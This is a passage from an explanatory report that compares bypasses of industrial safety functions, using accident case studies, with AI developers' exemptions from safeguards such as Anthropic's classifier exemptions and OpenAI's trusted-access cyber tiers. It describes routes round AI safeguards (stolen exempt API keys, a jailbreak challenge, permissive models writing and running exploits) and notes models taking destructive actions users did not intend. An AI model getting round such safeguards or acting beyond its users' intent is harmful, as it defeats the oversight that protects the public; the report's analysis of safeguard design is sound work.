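If demands are ten times as frequent during the 72-hour bypass as in the rest of the year, about 7.7 per cent of the year's demands arrive during the bypass, although it covers only 0.8 per cent of the time. The effective failure probability is then about 0.08, and the risk reduction falls from 76-fold to about 12-fold. Conversely, the formula overstates the risk when technicians choose a quiet day for a planned test.

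Plants can check this assumption by comparing their bypass log with a record of demands based on process readings rather than trips. If a plant had 40 demands over several years and three fell during bypasses, its best estimate of the share of demands that fall during bypasses would be 7.5 per cent, regardless of its bypass hours. Three events are too few for a precise figure, but they would be enough to cast doubt on an estimate of 0.8 per cent.

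### Why overlapping bypasses matter

Most serious hazards have more than one protection, so the danger of a bypass depends on what else is working at the time. If two layers protect against the same hazard, each with a PFD of 0.01, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail on a demand while in service is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose each layer is off for 1 per cent of the year, about 88 hours, with no compensating measures.

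| Timing of the two bypasses | Hours a year with both layers off | Chance that both layers fail on a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Never overlap | 0 | about 0.0003 |
| Independent of each other | about 0.9 | about 0.0004 |
| Coincide completely | about 88 | about 0.01 |

In this example, a hazard must get past two layers, each bypassed for 1 per cent of the year and each with a 0.01 probability of failing when in service. If the bypasses are timed independently, each layer has an effective failure probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0199, and multiplying the two gives about 0.0004. If the bypasses coincide, neither layer works for 1 per cent of the year, which contributes 0.01, and the rest of the year adds about 0.0001. The hazard is therefore about 25 times as likely to get past both layers when the bypasses coincide, yet the plant would report the same number of bypasses and the same bypass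 hours in both cases.

Compared with random timing, a rule against overlaps only reduces the probability from 0.0004 to 0.0003. The rule is useful because it prevents the third case, which well-meaning people can easily cause. For example, a maintenance planner may schedule the trip's repair and the relief valve's inspection for the same week because both need the same contractor.

HSE's guidance recognises this danger in general terms. Following the psychologist James Reason, it explains that major incidents occur when defects in several risk control systems coincide. But its worked example sets indicators for each system separately, so two systems could each stay within tolerance while their gaps coincided. One of HSE's options for summarising results is more helpful, because it turns a site's indicator red if the indicator for any single installation is red. A plant could similarly report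 the hazard with the least protection, so that averaging would not hide it behind good results elsewhere.

Another option is to weight each bypass by the risk it adds. If the trip on Goteti's vessel is off for 72 hours with the relief valve in service, the chance of an accident in that time is 0.1 demands a year × 0.0082 years × the valve's PFD of 0.01, or about 8 in a million. If someone has also isolated the relief valve, the chance is a hundred times higher, about 8 in 10,000, even though the trip contributes the same 72 bypass hours.

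A plant can add up these probabilities across all its hazards, which makes their sum a better measure than total hours. To calculate them, it needs a demand rate for each hazard and a list of the other protections and their current state. A database like Port Arthur's would supply part of this information.

### Outage limits and combined risk at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants use both time limits and a calculation of the combined risk. In the United States, a reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and how long the reactor may run without it (the "allowed outage time" or "completion time"). Many pressurised-water reactors have two separate sets of emergency cooling equipment, called trains. Under the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, operators typically have 72 hours to restore one train before they must start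 shutting the reactor down. If neither train can provide enough cooling, they must begin preparing for shutdown within one hour and have the reactor shut down within seven hours.

This rule covers overlaps inside one system, but equipment in different systems can also be out of service together, each item within its own limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maintenance rule therefore requires plants to assess and manage the added risk before maintenance. Plants usually do this with a computer model that estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged with that exact combination of equipment out of service. Engineers call the result configuration risk. The added probability of core damage is the increase in the yearly rate multiplied by the length of the outage.

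Suppose a reactor's normal rate of core damage is 1 in 100,000 years, and removing either an emergency diesel generator or a backup feedwater pump raises it to 5 in 100,000 years. Each outage lasts 72 hours. If the plant takes the outages one after the other, they add about 0.7 in a million to the probability of core damage. If it takes both at once and the rate rises to 50 in 100,000 years, they add about 4 in a million, although the total equipment hours are the same. These rates are invented, but they show why the risk has to be calculated for the items together.

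Industry guidance that the Commission endorses divides the results into three bands. If a configuration adds a risk of less than one in a million, normal work controls are enough. If it adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the plant should also take steps to manage the risk, such as shortening the job or protecting the remaining equipment. Plants should not normally choose to enter a configuration that adds more than one in 100,000.

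Some American plants may also calculate their outage limits from the current configuration. In simplified form, the limit is the time it takes for the added probability of core damage to reach one in 100,000, with a maximum of 30 days. With only the generator out, the invented reactor would take about 91 days to reach that level, so the 30-day maximum would apply. With the pump out as well, the limit would drop to about a week, a difference that a fixed limit for each item could not reflect.

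The Commission also publishes the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which resembles the comparison Kenexis recommends. It compares the time that important safety trains were unavailable over a rolling three-year period with a baseline. It weights each train by its contribution to the risk of core damage, so an hour without a crucial train counts for more than an hour without a minor one. It also includes a term for equipment that failed to start or run. Each weight is calculated with the other trains in their usual state, so the index does not measure the extra danger of two trains being out together. Plants rely on the assessment they make before each job to account for that danger.

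## What do field data and accidents show about bypasses?

The formulas for bypass risk assume that demands are no more common during a bypass than at other times, and that someone knows which other protections are working. Accident investigations provide some of the most detailed public evidence on whether these assumptions hold in real plants.

*Management of the integrity of safety instrumented systems* (2014), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, draws on investigations of offshore installations by Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority. It concludes that operators need to monitor how much a safety system's performance varies during maintenance. In one case, maintenance removed redundancy before an accident, and the thesis argues that operators using its framework would have been advised against that work. This is weak evidence for the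 framework because the framework came out of the same investigations. But the concern is sound, since annual averages hide such short gaps in protection.

Four well-documented accidents show in more detail how a protection came to be off, who knew, and whether counting bypasses could have given a warning.

### A skipped gas wash at Sterigenics

Sterigenics ran a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. The main account of the plant's 2004 accident is *Sterigenics* (2006), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the end of each sterilisation cycle, a pump removed about 60 per cent of the gas from the chamber. "Gas washes" then repeatedly filled the chamber with nitrogen or air and emptied it, until too little ethylene oxide remained to explode. Opening the door before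 then was unsafe because it also opened a vent to an oxidiser, a pollution-control device with an open flame.

On 19 August 2004, technicians were looking for a fault in one chamber's gas injection system. They ran a test with 125 pounds of ethylene oxide and no products in the chamber, and found nothing wrong. Eager to get the chamber back into production, they asked the maintenance supervisor for permission to skip the gas washes. The supervisor agreed and told a technician the password. Minutes later the technician opened the door, and the remaining gas, about 50 pounds, began to flow towards the flame. The gas exploded, and flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers during a shift, but nobody was there when the gas exploded.

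Much of the approval process worked as intended. The control system required a manager's password, the technicians asked before acting, and someone with authority approved the request. But the supervisor, like the technicians, mistakenly believed that the washes only removed gas absorbed by the products, and that an empty chamber therefore did not need them. Of the ten employees the Board interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew how much gas the first evacuation left behind. A company trainer had explained this in 1997, before the supervisor joined. The chamber's instruments could not reveal the mistake because they measured pressure, not the concentration of ethylene oxide. The Board estimates that the concentration was about 18 per cent, well above the 2.6 per cent at which the gas can burn.

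An earlier explosion could have alerted the company. In 1997, an operator at a sister plant in Vernon, also in California, confused two chambers and opened one in the middle of its cycle. That accident involved no bypass, because operators ran the Vernon chambers by hand. Company officials believed the same thing could not happen at Ontario, where automatic controls kept the doors shut, but anyone with the password could bypass those controls.

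The override at Ontario lasted minutes, so it would have added almost nothing to the month's bypass hours. If the plant had counted a skipped wash as a bypass, its number of new bypasses would have risen by one, but too late for anyone to act on it. A log could have helped only if staff had skipped washes before and a manager had asked why.

### Two bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, some operators habitually bypassed a safety function. The plant used a 4,500-gallon vessel called a residue treater to break down methomyl, an insecticide, in waste solvent that it later burned as fuel. Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that operators were supposed to put clean solvent in the vessel, circulate it and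 heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste. The methomyl would then decompose as it arrived and never build up. Automatic controls called interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

The heater, however, could only bring the solvent to about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock at start-up and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was five to ten degrees too cold. The first methomyl to decompose supplied the missing heat. This had worked in previous start-ups without causing an explosion.

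In August 2008, staff were restarting the unit after replacing the vessel and the control system. They skipped the solvent step, so the vessel was cold and nearly empty when an operator opened the feed valve at about 4 a.m. on 28 August. The operators had bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, and programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass. Problems elsewhere in the unit had raised the waste's methomyl content to as much as 40 per cent, nearly twice the normal level. By evening, the decomposing chemicals were heating the vessel. The relief system could not relieve the pressure from so much methomyl, and the vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. The explosion fatally injured two operators whom control room staff had sent to find out why the pressure was rising. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to shelter indoors.

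The same bypass therefore posed very different risks on different days. In earlier start-ups it let waste into a large volume of solvent that was slightly too cold, but this time it let concentrated waste into an almost empty vessel. A log that recorded only the interlock's name and the hours bypassed would not have shown the difference.

The accident is also an extreme case of demands coinciding with bypasses. If a plant needs an interlock only at start-up, and operators bypass it at every start-up, it is unavailable every time it is needed, even if it is off for only 18.5 hours a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the time. At Bayer, operators bypassed the temperature interlock because it was about to stop them from opening the valve.

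Knowledge of the bypasses was scattered. Some operators knew about the habit, and the programmers presumably knew about the circulation interlock. The team that analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 assumed the interlocks would be active and operators followed the written procedure, so it recommended no further protection. On the day of the accident, the night shift did not tell the day shift that it had started filling the vessel. Neither the electronic log nor the handover meetings mentioned the missing solvent. The outside operator on the day shift therefore assumed the vessel was empty and did not take the sample that might have revealed the problem. The Board concluded a proper handover would most likely have prevented the accident, so the bypasses were not its only cause.

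The data needed to count bypasses may well have existed, because the new control system had a colour-coded screen that displayed the status of every safety interlock. It is less clear who could set a bypass, because the Board contradicts itself. In one passage it describes a password that control-room operators did not have, and in another it blames the lack of password control for letting staff bypass the interlocks.

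Either interlock alone would have kept the valve shut, so both must have been off by about 4 a.m. If they stayed off until the explosion, together they added 37 bypass hours, which would hardly stand out against the imagined plant's monthly total of 884. A count of concurrent bypasses would have been more useful, since both interlocks protected against the same hazard. But Bayer classed the circulation interlock as "operating" rather than safety, so a count limited to safety interlocks would have missed the overlap.

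A record of repeated bypasses offered the best chance of a warning. It would have shown operators bypassing the same interlock at one start-up after another, and a manager who asked why would have learned about the heater. This could have happened well before August 2008, in time to fix the heater or redesign the procedure.

The plant had also lost a protection that nobody had chosen to bypass. An analyser that checked the unit's air for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical stored nearby, began giving false alarms in May 2008, and technicians had not fixed it by August. On the night of the explosion, staff in the plant's emergency centre did not know it was out of service and assumed it would warn them of a leak. A bypass count would miss a gap like this unless it was paired with a list of failed equipment.

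### Fire pumps on Piper Alpha

Explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The platform had diesel pumps that could start automatically to supply its firefighting system with seawater, but the crew had switched them to manual while divers were in the water, because a pump that started unexpectedly could pull a diver towards its intake. According to IChemE, this was more cautious than company policy required, and a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. Someone now had to reach the pumps to start them, and the fire made that impossible.

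The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* treats this as a case of putting personal safety ahead of process safety. The pumps were a real danger to divers, but everyone on the platform was also in danger if the pumps did not start. A bypass record showing how many hours a year the platform went without automatic pumps could have helped managers compare these dangers and ask whether the crew needed to switch off every pump whenever anyone was diving.

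But the company already knew about the practice from the audit five years before the disaster, and the crew continued it. More precise figures would have made little difference unless someone had a duty to act on them. Setting a tolerance, as HSE recommends for other indicators, would help create that duty.

It is also uncertain how much the pumps would have helped. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990), covering Lord Cullen's public inquiry, reported that scale would have blocked many of the deluge heads, the nozzles that spray water on a fire. Even if the crew had left the pumps on automatic all year, with no bypass to report, the firefighting system could still have worked badly.

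Another protection was missing before the disaster. Workers had removed a relief valve for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover over the opening. The night crew started the connected pump without knowing that the valve was gone. Cullen concluded that the first explosion probably followed a leak at the opening. A safety controller's log would not have included that valve. The platform relied on its permit-to-work system, the paperwork for authorising maintenance, to tell crews that the valve had been removed.

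Cullen criticised the operator, Occidental, for being too easily satisfied that the permit system worked. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's summary, the company took a lack of feedback about problems as a sign that all was well. A manager could make the same mistake with an empty bypass log.

### Silenced alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later testified that the crew had kept the fire and gas alarm system "inhibited" for a year so false alarms would not wake people, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes inhibiting certain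 gas detectors as standard practice, based on this testimony. An inhibited detector could still report gas to a control panel, but no alarm would sound.

The rig's owner, Transocean, denied that this amounted to a bypass. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill*, it described hundreds of alarms as "not bypassed and monitored from the bridge". A person on the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions required it, and the company argued that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* says that inhibited detectors still worked and that the bridge could see their readings. It gives the example of a cabin detector that might mistake shower steam for smoke.

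Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a bypass. The detectors could still find gas, but they no longer warned the whole crew automatically. If the automatic alarm was the safety function, the crew had bypassed it and relied on the bridge watch as the compensating measure. By that definition, each alarm inhibited for a year would have added 8,760 bypass hours, which would stand out in almost any total. If Transocean regarded the setting as normal, however, the inhibited alarms would have added nothing to the total.

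The substitute protection also relied on the bridge watch, whose job was demanding. The National Academies describe a system through which the watch could monitor the rig's position, drilling, power and machinery as well as fire and gas. Marszal's objection to relying on a busy control-room operator during a bypass seems to apply here too.

On the night of the explosion, several gas alarms did reach the bridge. Nobody there shut down the engines, which could ignite gas drawn in through their ventilation. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedures on when to shut them down, and that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engines. A bypass count could not have revealed that the detectors were not set up to shut the engines down automatically, because it only counts functions that exist and have been bypassed.

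Some gas detectors were also bypassed or broken, and the crew had bypassed an automatic shutdown system. It is less clear whether silencing the alarms led to deaths. All 11 victims were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the area where the crew handled drilling mud. Those on the drill floor probably died in the initial explosions, so an alarm could have saved them only if it had sounded early enough for them to escape.

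### Would a count have given a warning?

The measures that a plant can calculate from a bypass log would have picked up these cases to very different degrees.

| Accident | Time off | Who knew | Measure most likely to reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterigenics | Minutes | Technicians and their supervisor | Repeated overrides, if there had been any | Too brief to affect bypass hours |
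| Bayer CropScience | About 18 hours, plus earlier start-ups | Some operators and programmers | Repeated or concurrent bypasses | One interlock not classed as a safety interlock |
| Piper Alpha | During diving, a practice at least five years old | The crew, and the company through its audit | Bypass hours | Managers accepted the practice |
| Deepwater Horizon | About a year | Crew members, including the technician | Bypasses in force or bypass hours | The owner did not regard it as a bypass |

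Total bypass hours would have drawn attention to the fire pumps and silenced alarms, whose effect on the outcome is hardest to establish, and given almost no weight to the overrides at Sterigenics and Bayer, which led directly to the explosions. The four accidents show that a plant should not ignore a bypass just because it is short, especially during a start-up or a test, when people are more likely to do something the designers did not expect. Four cases are too few to suggest that short bypasses are generally more dangerous than long ones.

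A plant could also use a bypass log to correct the assumptions in its hazard analysis. Bayer's team relied on an interlock that some operators routinely bypassed. At the Sterigenics plant, the original 1993 analysis listed the consequence of the door opening with ethylene oxide inside as "no effect" because automatic controls would prevent harm. It did not cover the possibility that someone might override those controls. If reviewers first look at which functions staff bypass, and when, they can check whether the protection they are relying on is likely to be there.

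### Do plants with more bypasses have more accidents?

No published study seems to compare plants' bypass counts with their later accidents. Accident reports can't provide this comparison, because investigators rarely study days when someone bypassed a safety function and nothing happened.

Suppose investigators find a bypass in three of the four accidents that occurred during 1,000 start-ups. If operators used a bypass in 300 of the start-ups, the accident rate was 1 per cent with a bypass and about 0.14 per cent without one, a sevenfold difference. If they used a bypass in 750, the rate was 0.4 per cent either way. The four accident reports would look the same in both cases. Someone would have to count the uneventful start-ups with and without a bypass to tell which case applied, which is another reason to keep a complete log.

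Serious accidents are also too rare for a small study to settle the question. If 500 plants with few bypasses each had a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and 500 plants with many bypasses had them twice as often, researchers would expect about five accidents in the first group and ten in the second over ten years. But if both groups were equally safe and had 15 accidents between them, at least ten would still fall in the second group about 15 per cent of the time by chance. A study of 1,000 plants over a decade could therefore miss a doubling of the risk or leave it in doubt.

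Even a clear correlation between bypasses and accidents would have more than one explanation. Old plants may have unreliable instruments, which lead to more bypasses, and also corroded pipes, which lead to more leaks. Bypass counts could then help predict accidents even if the bypasses caused few of them. A regulator could still use the counts to choose which plants to inspect, but the correlation would not show that a plant could become safer by cutting its bypasses.

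The case for counting bypasses currently rests mainly on the fact that a bypassed function cannot respond to a demand, and on accidents in which this mattered. That is enough to justify keeping a complete log and investigating overlaps, repeats and overruns, but not treating a plant with 800 bypass hours as twice as dangerous as one with 400.

Researchers could make progress faster by studying demands that arrive during a bypass, which CCPS already lists as near misses. If 100 plants each had ten demands a year and 1 per cent of them arrived during a bypass, the group would record about ten such events a year. If each plant averaged one major accident in 1,000 years, the group would have one only about once a decade. Researchers could use the near misses to test whether plants with more bypass hours face more demands without protection, and whether those demands cluster around start-ups and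 repairs.

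## Which AI safeguards are switched off, for whom and on what terms?

AI developers loosen safeguards for selected users in four main ways. They can stop a classifier from blocking, move the threshold at which a filter acts, supply a more permissive model, or reduce the record-keeping and monitoring that would reveal misuse afterwards. Each developer sets its own terms, and one programme often combines several of these changes.

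### What changes for the user

Exempting a user from a classifier leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards redirect requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only vetted users can use it.

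Raising a filter's threshold leaves the filter on but makes it act less often, like raising a high-pressure trip from 3.75 bar to 3.9 bar. Cloud customers can often do this themselves. By 2025, developers who used Google's Gemini models through its programming interface could choose how readily the filters blocked harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, or turn those filters off. Protections against content that endangers children stayed on. Microsoft let customers of its Azure OpenAI service change the thresholds but required them to apply before turning the filters off. These settings are also exemptions, but a count that mixed them with individually vetted exemptions would mean very little.

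Developers also adjust filters for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Nobody received an exemption, and the equivalent change at a plant would be a new trip setting, which would go through management of change. Such an update can still lower a count of exemptions, because people whose questions no longer trigger the filter have no reason to ask for one.

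Supplying a different model can matter far more than loosening a filter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two on an internal test of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with the filters around it loosened for approved users. The increase was small because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent.

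The test used unusually aggressive requests, so loosening the filters may have more effect in everyday security work. Still, the results show that two exempt accounts can differ enormously. A developer that counted only accounts with a classifier turned off would miss the change that had by far the larger effect on this test.

Many businesses reduce monitoring by asking for "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's replies. They usually have good reasons, such as protecting confidential client data, but the developer then has little to examine if it later suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company's more permissive models may come with limits on such "no-visibility uses". When a user has both a permissive model and zero retention, two protections against the same misuse are missing,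 which is equivalent to a concurrent bypass in an industrial plant.

### Exemptions from Anthropic's weapons classifiers

When Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers in May 2025, it exempted some users from them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that these users had legitimate business needs that the classifiers would have obstructed. Staff vetted each one by hand, checking that the organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and protected its information well.

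Anthropic considered two ways an attacker could exploit an exemption: getting through the vetting or stealing an exempt customer's API key. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use the model, and anyone who copies it can send requests as that customer. Anthropic therefore paid outside firms to look for leaked keys, and in particular for markets selling keys from exempt organisations. It also monitored how exempt customers used the model and set security requirements for them. It judged misuse by this route unlikely.

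A stolen exempt key would have saved an attacker a lot of work. Anthropic publicly challenged people to get past an earlier version of the classifiers and extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Their answers also tended to be less detailed than those from a model without safeguards. With an exempt key, an attacker would face only the model's refusal training, and Anthropic notes that publicly known tricks can get round refusals in most AI models.

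Anthropic still offered possible exemptions of this kind in 2026. In a call for research on rare diseases, it told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions".

### Equivalent assurance

Anthropic's safety policy at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to set criteria for sharing a version of a model with reduced safeguards and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting with secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response procedures.

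This resembles the rule in IEC 61511 that a plant may run with a safety device bypassed only if compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Anthropic's wording is arguably stricter, since the company asked for equivalence, but outsiders can see much less evidence. The published report leaves out sensitive detail and supports the claim with a short description of the vetting and a paragraph on why misuse is unlikely. Marszal's "alternate protection plan" for a plant would be far more specific.

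Substitutes for bypassed safety functions and for AI safeguards also work differently. An operator who stands in for a tank's automatic shut-off does the same job by stopping the flow. Vetting makes a harmful request less likely but does not block one, much as choosing a quiet day for a test makes it less likely that the shut-off will be needed. Monitoring can catch the misuse, but only after the model has answered.

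Late detection may still be good enough for weapons, because Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In plant terms, the process safety time is long, so a reviewer who spotted the pattern within a few days could cut off the account before the attacker had learned enough. Anthropic was unsure about this, because someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Monitoring after the fact is a weaker substitute in cybersecurity, where a user who asks for a working exploit may need only one good answer.

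Equivalence would also be very hard to prove with numbers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone seeking help with a weapon, and the classifier stops 19 out of 20 such people. One ordinary account in 200,000 would get dangerous help, so the substitute controls would have to keep exempt accounts at or below that rate. A developer with 300 exempt accounts could not tell from experience whether its controls did so. Even if its vetting achieved nothing, it would expect only 0.03 malicious accounts among the 300 and would probably see no misuse.

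These invented figures also favour the developer, because they assume that attackers are no more interested in exempt accounts than in others. An attacker has more to gain from an exempt account, just as operators are more likely to bypass a trip when it is about to act. Anthropic considered confident numerical estimates of the risk infeasible, so in practice "equivalent" had to be a matter of judgement.

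### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has the most detailed public terms of any of these exemptions. It loosens safeguards against hacking for security professionals but keeps others, such as those for biology. Anthropic revised the programme on 6 October 2026, and it now has three tiers of access instead of one. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, while organisations can apply for any tier but need an enterprise or API account for the upper two.

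| Tier | Intended work | Users per organisation | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 | As above, plus phishing-resistant login, company accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks |
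| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Uses that remain off limits in every tier include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may also find permitted work blocked, because Anthropic is still refining the safeguards.

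Applicants need stronger evidence for the higher tiers. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together, and the applicant must show what it cannot do with Red Team Access. This requirement resembles a plant's rule that operators need an acceptable reason for each bypass. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves much less time for scrutiny but suits an organisation under attack.

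The caps on the upper tiers apply to each organisation, and all of its administrators count towards them. If an organisation exceeds a cap, every workspace loses the looser safeguards until the total is back within the limit. Adding a seventy-sixth person under Red Team Access would therefore restore the safeguards for the other 75. This may interrupt legitimate work, but it favours protection and gives administrators a strong reason to keep their lists up to date.

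The caps do not limit the programme as a whole. A hundred organisations with Red Team Access could have up to 7,500 users between them, and a single user with automated tools could send far more requests than a team working by hand. Defense Access, the lowest tier, can also cover people who do not need it. On Anthropic's Team plans, it applies to everyone because access cannot be split between users. Enterprise administrators can assign it by role.

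Anthropic relies on the organisation's own attestation for some of the security controls and can enforce others. Even after approval, a workspace on its API console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which should make stolen keys much less useful to an attacker.

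By default, the programme covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent work such as bug bounties. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Clients may receive finished work or use a restricted defensive product, but they may not direct the model themselves.

Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero retention for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts AI models, does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore currently admits only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption, so every participant there has that exemption as well as the programme's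 own.

Anthropic plans to replace zero retention with a system it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and, according to Anthropic, will by default do any human review themselves. That would preserve a record, but the organisation that benefits from an exemption would also check how its own staff use it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

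OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone fixing it or someone attacking it, and that safeguards had therefore hampered honest work. The pilot aimed to reduce this problem for users who verified their identity. Security teams that needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

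In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. It also added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI wanted to approve people through objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, because it did not think it should decide case by case who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic was far more selective with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations were getting access.

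OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. With trusted access, which reduced classifier-based refusals, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI still blocked users with trusted access from activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

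The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work and reserves Red for tasks such as penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but need another approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

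With Daybreak Blue approval, GPT-6 Sol refuses less, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards, so a record listing only the tier would not show what a user can do. OpenAI's descriptions of the tier also differ. The August announcement says Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, while the current help page says most existing safeguards continue to apply. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Blue bypasses a filter or only changes its threshold.

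After approval, the standard safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and, on recent models, someone turns it on for the request. This arrangement is much like a plant's master "Bypass Enable" key. With some earlier models, however, a request sent through OpenAI's programming interface uses the highest tier available to the project unless the user specifies otherwise. OpenAI changed this default with GPT-6.1 Terra, which uses standard safeguards unless the user selects Daybreak for the request. The change should prevent people from using an exemption accidentally.

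OpenAI also warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means the model does something its user did not intend. Checking the user's identity offers little protection against this, because an honest user can still set off a destructive action. For this risk, OpenAI recommends keeping the model away from sensitive systems and the open internet. It also encourages, but does not require, a review mode that checks risky actions before the model carries them out. This review is much closer to a plant's compensating measure than an identity check is, because it can stop the action itself.

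One exemption can also serve many organisations. OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak customers use it in products for others, but *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, that may use the models on their clients' behalf. The partners keep control of the models. A count of approved organisations would include Accenture once, however many clients' systems its staff examined.

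### Access for biology

Cybersecurity programmes let defenders look for flaws before attackers find them. The case for exemptions in biology is similar, because scientists developing vaccines may need to ask about the same organisms as someone planning an attack. For this reason, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a "less restricted version" of its services. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

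OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a separate route for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models. Organisations are limited to the uses described in their approved application. They must name someone responsible for overseeing access and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary. The duty to report usefully supplements monitoring, since an employer may notice suspicious behaviour in the laboratory that would not appear in any record of prompts.

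For more advanced research, OpenAI offers a family of specialised models called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers with different biological safeguards. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, while Research covers work at the frontier of biology and includes the newest model. OpenAI monitors Research less strictly than Discovery, so Research members have both more capable models and less monitoring, though the scrutiny of Research applicants may partly make up for the lighter monitoring. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

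Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its Fable models redirect professional biology and drug-development questions to Opus models, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and announced that it had enrolled its "first participants", without saying how many. In the same announcement, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Those subscriptions carry the normal safeguards, so they should not count as exemptions.

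### Governments, evaluators and staff

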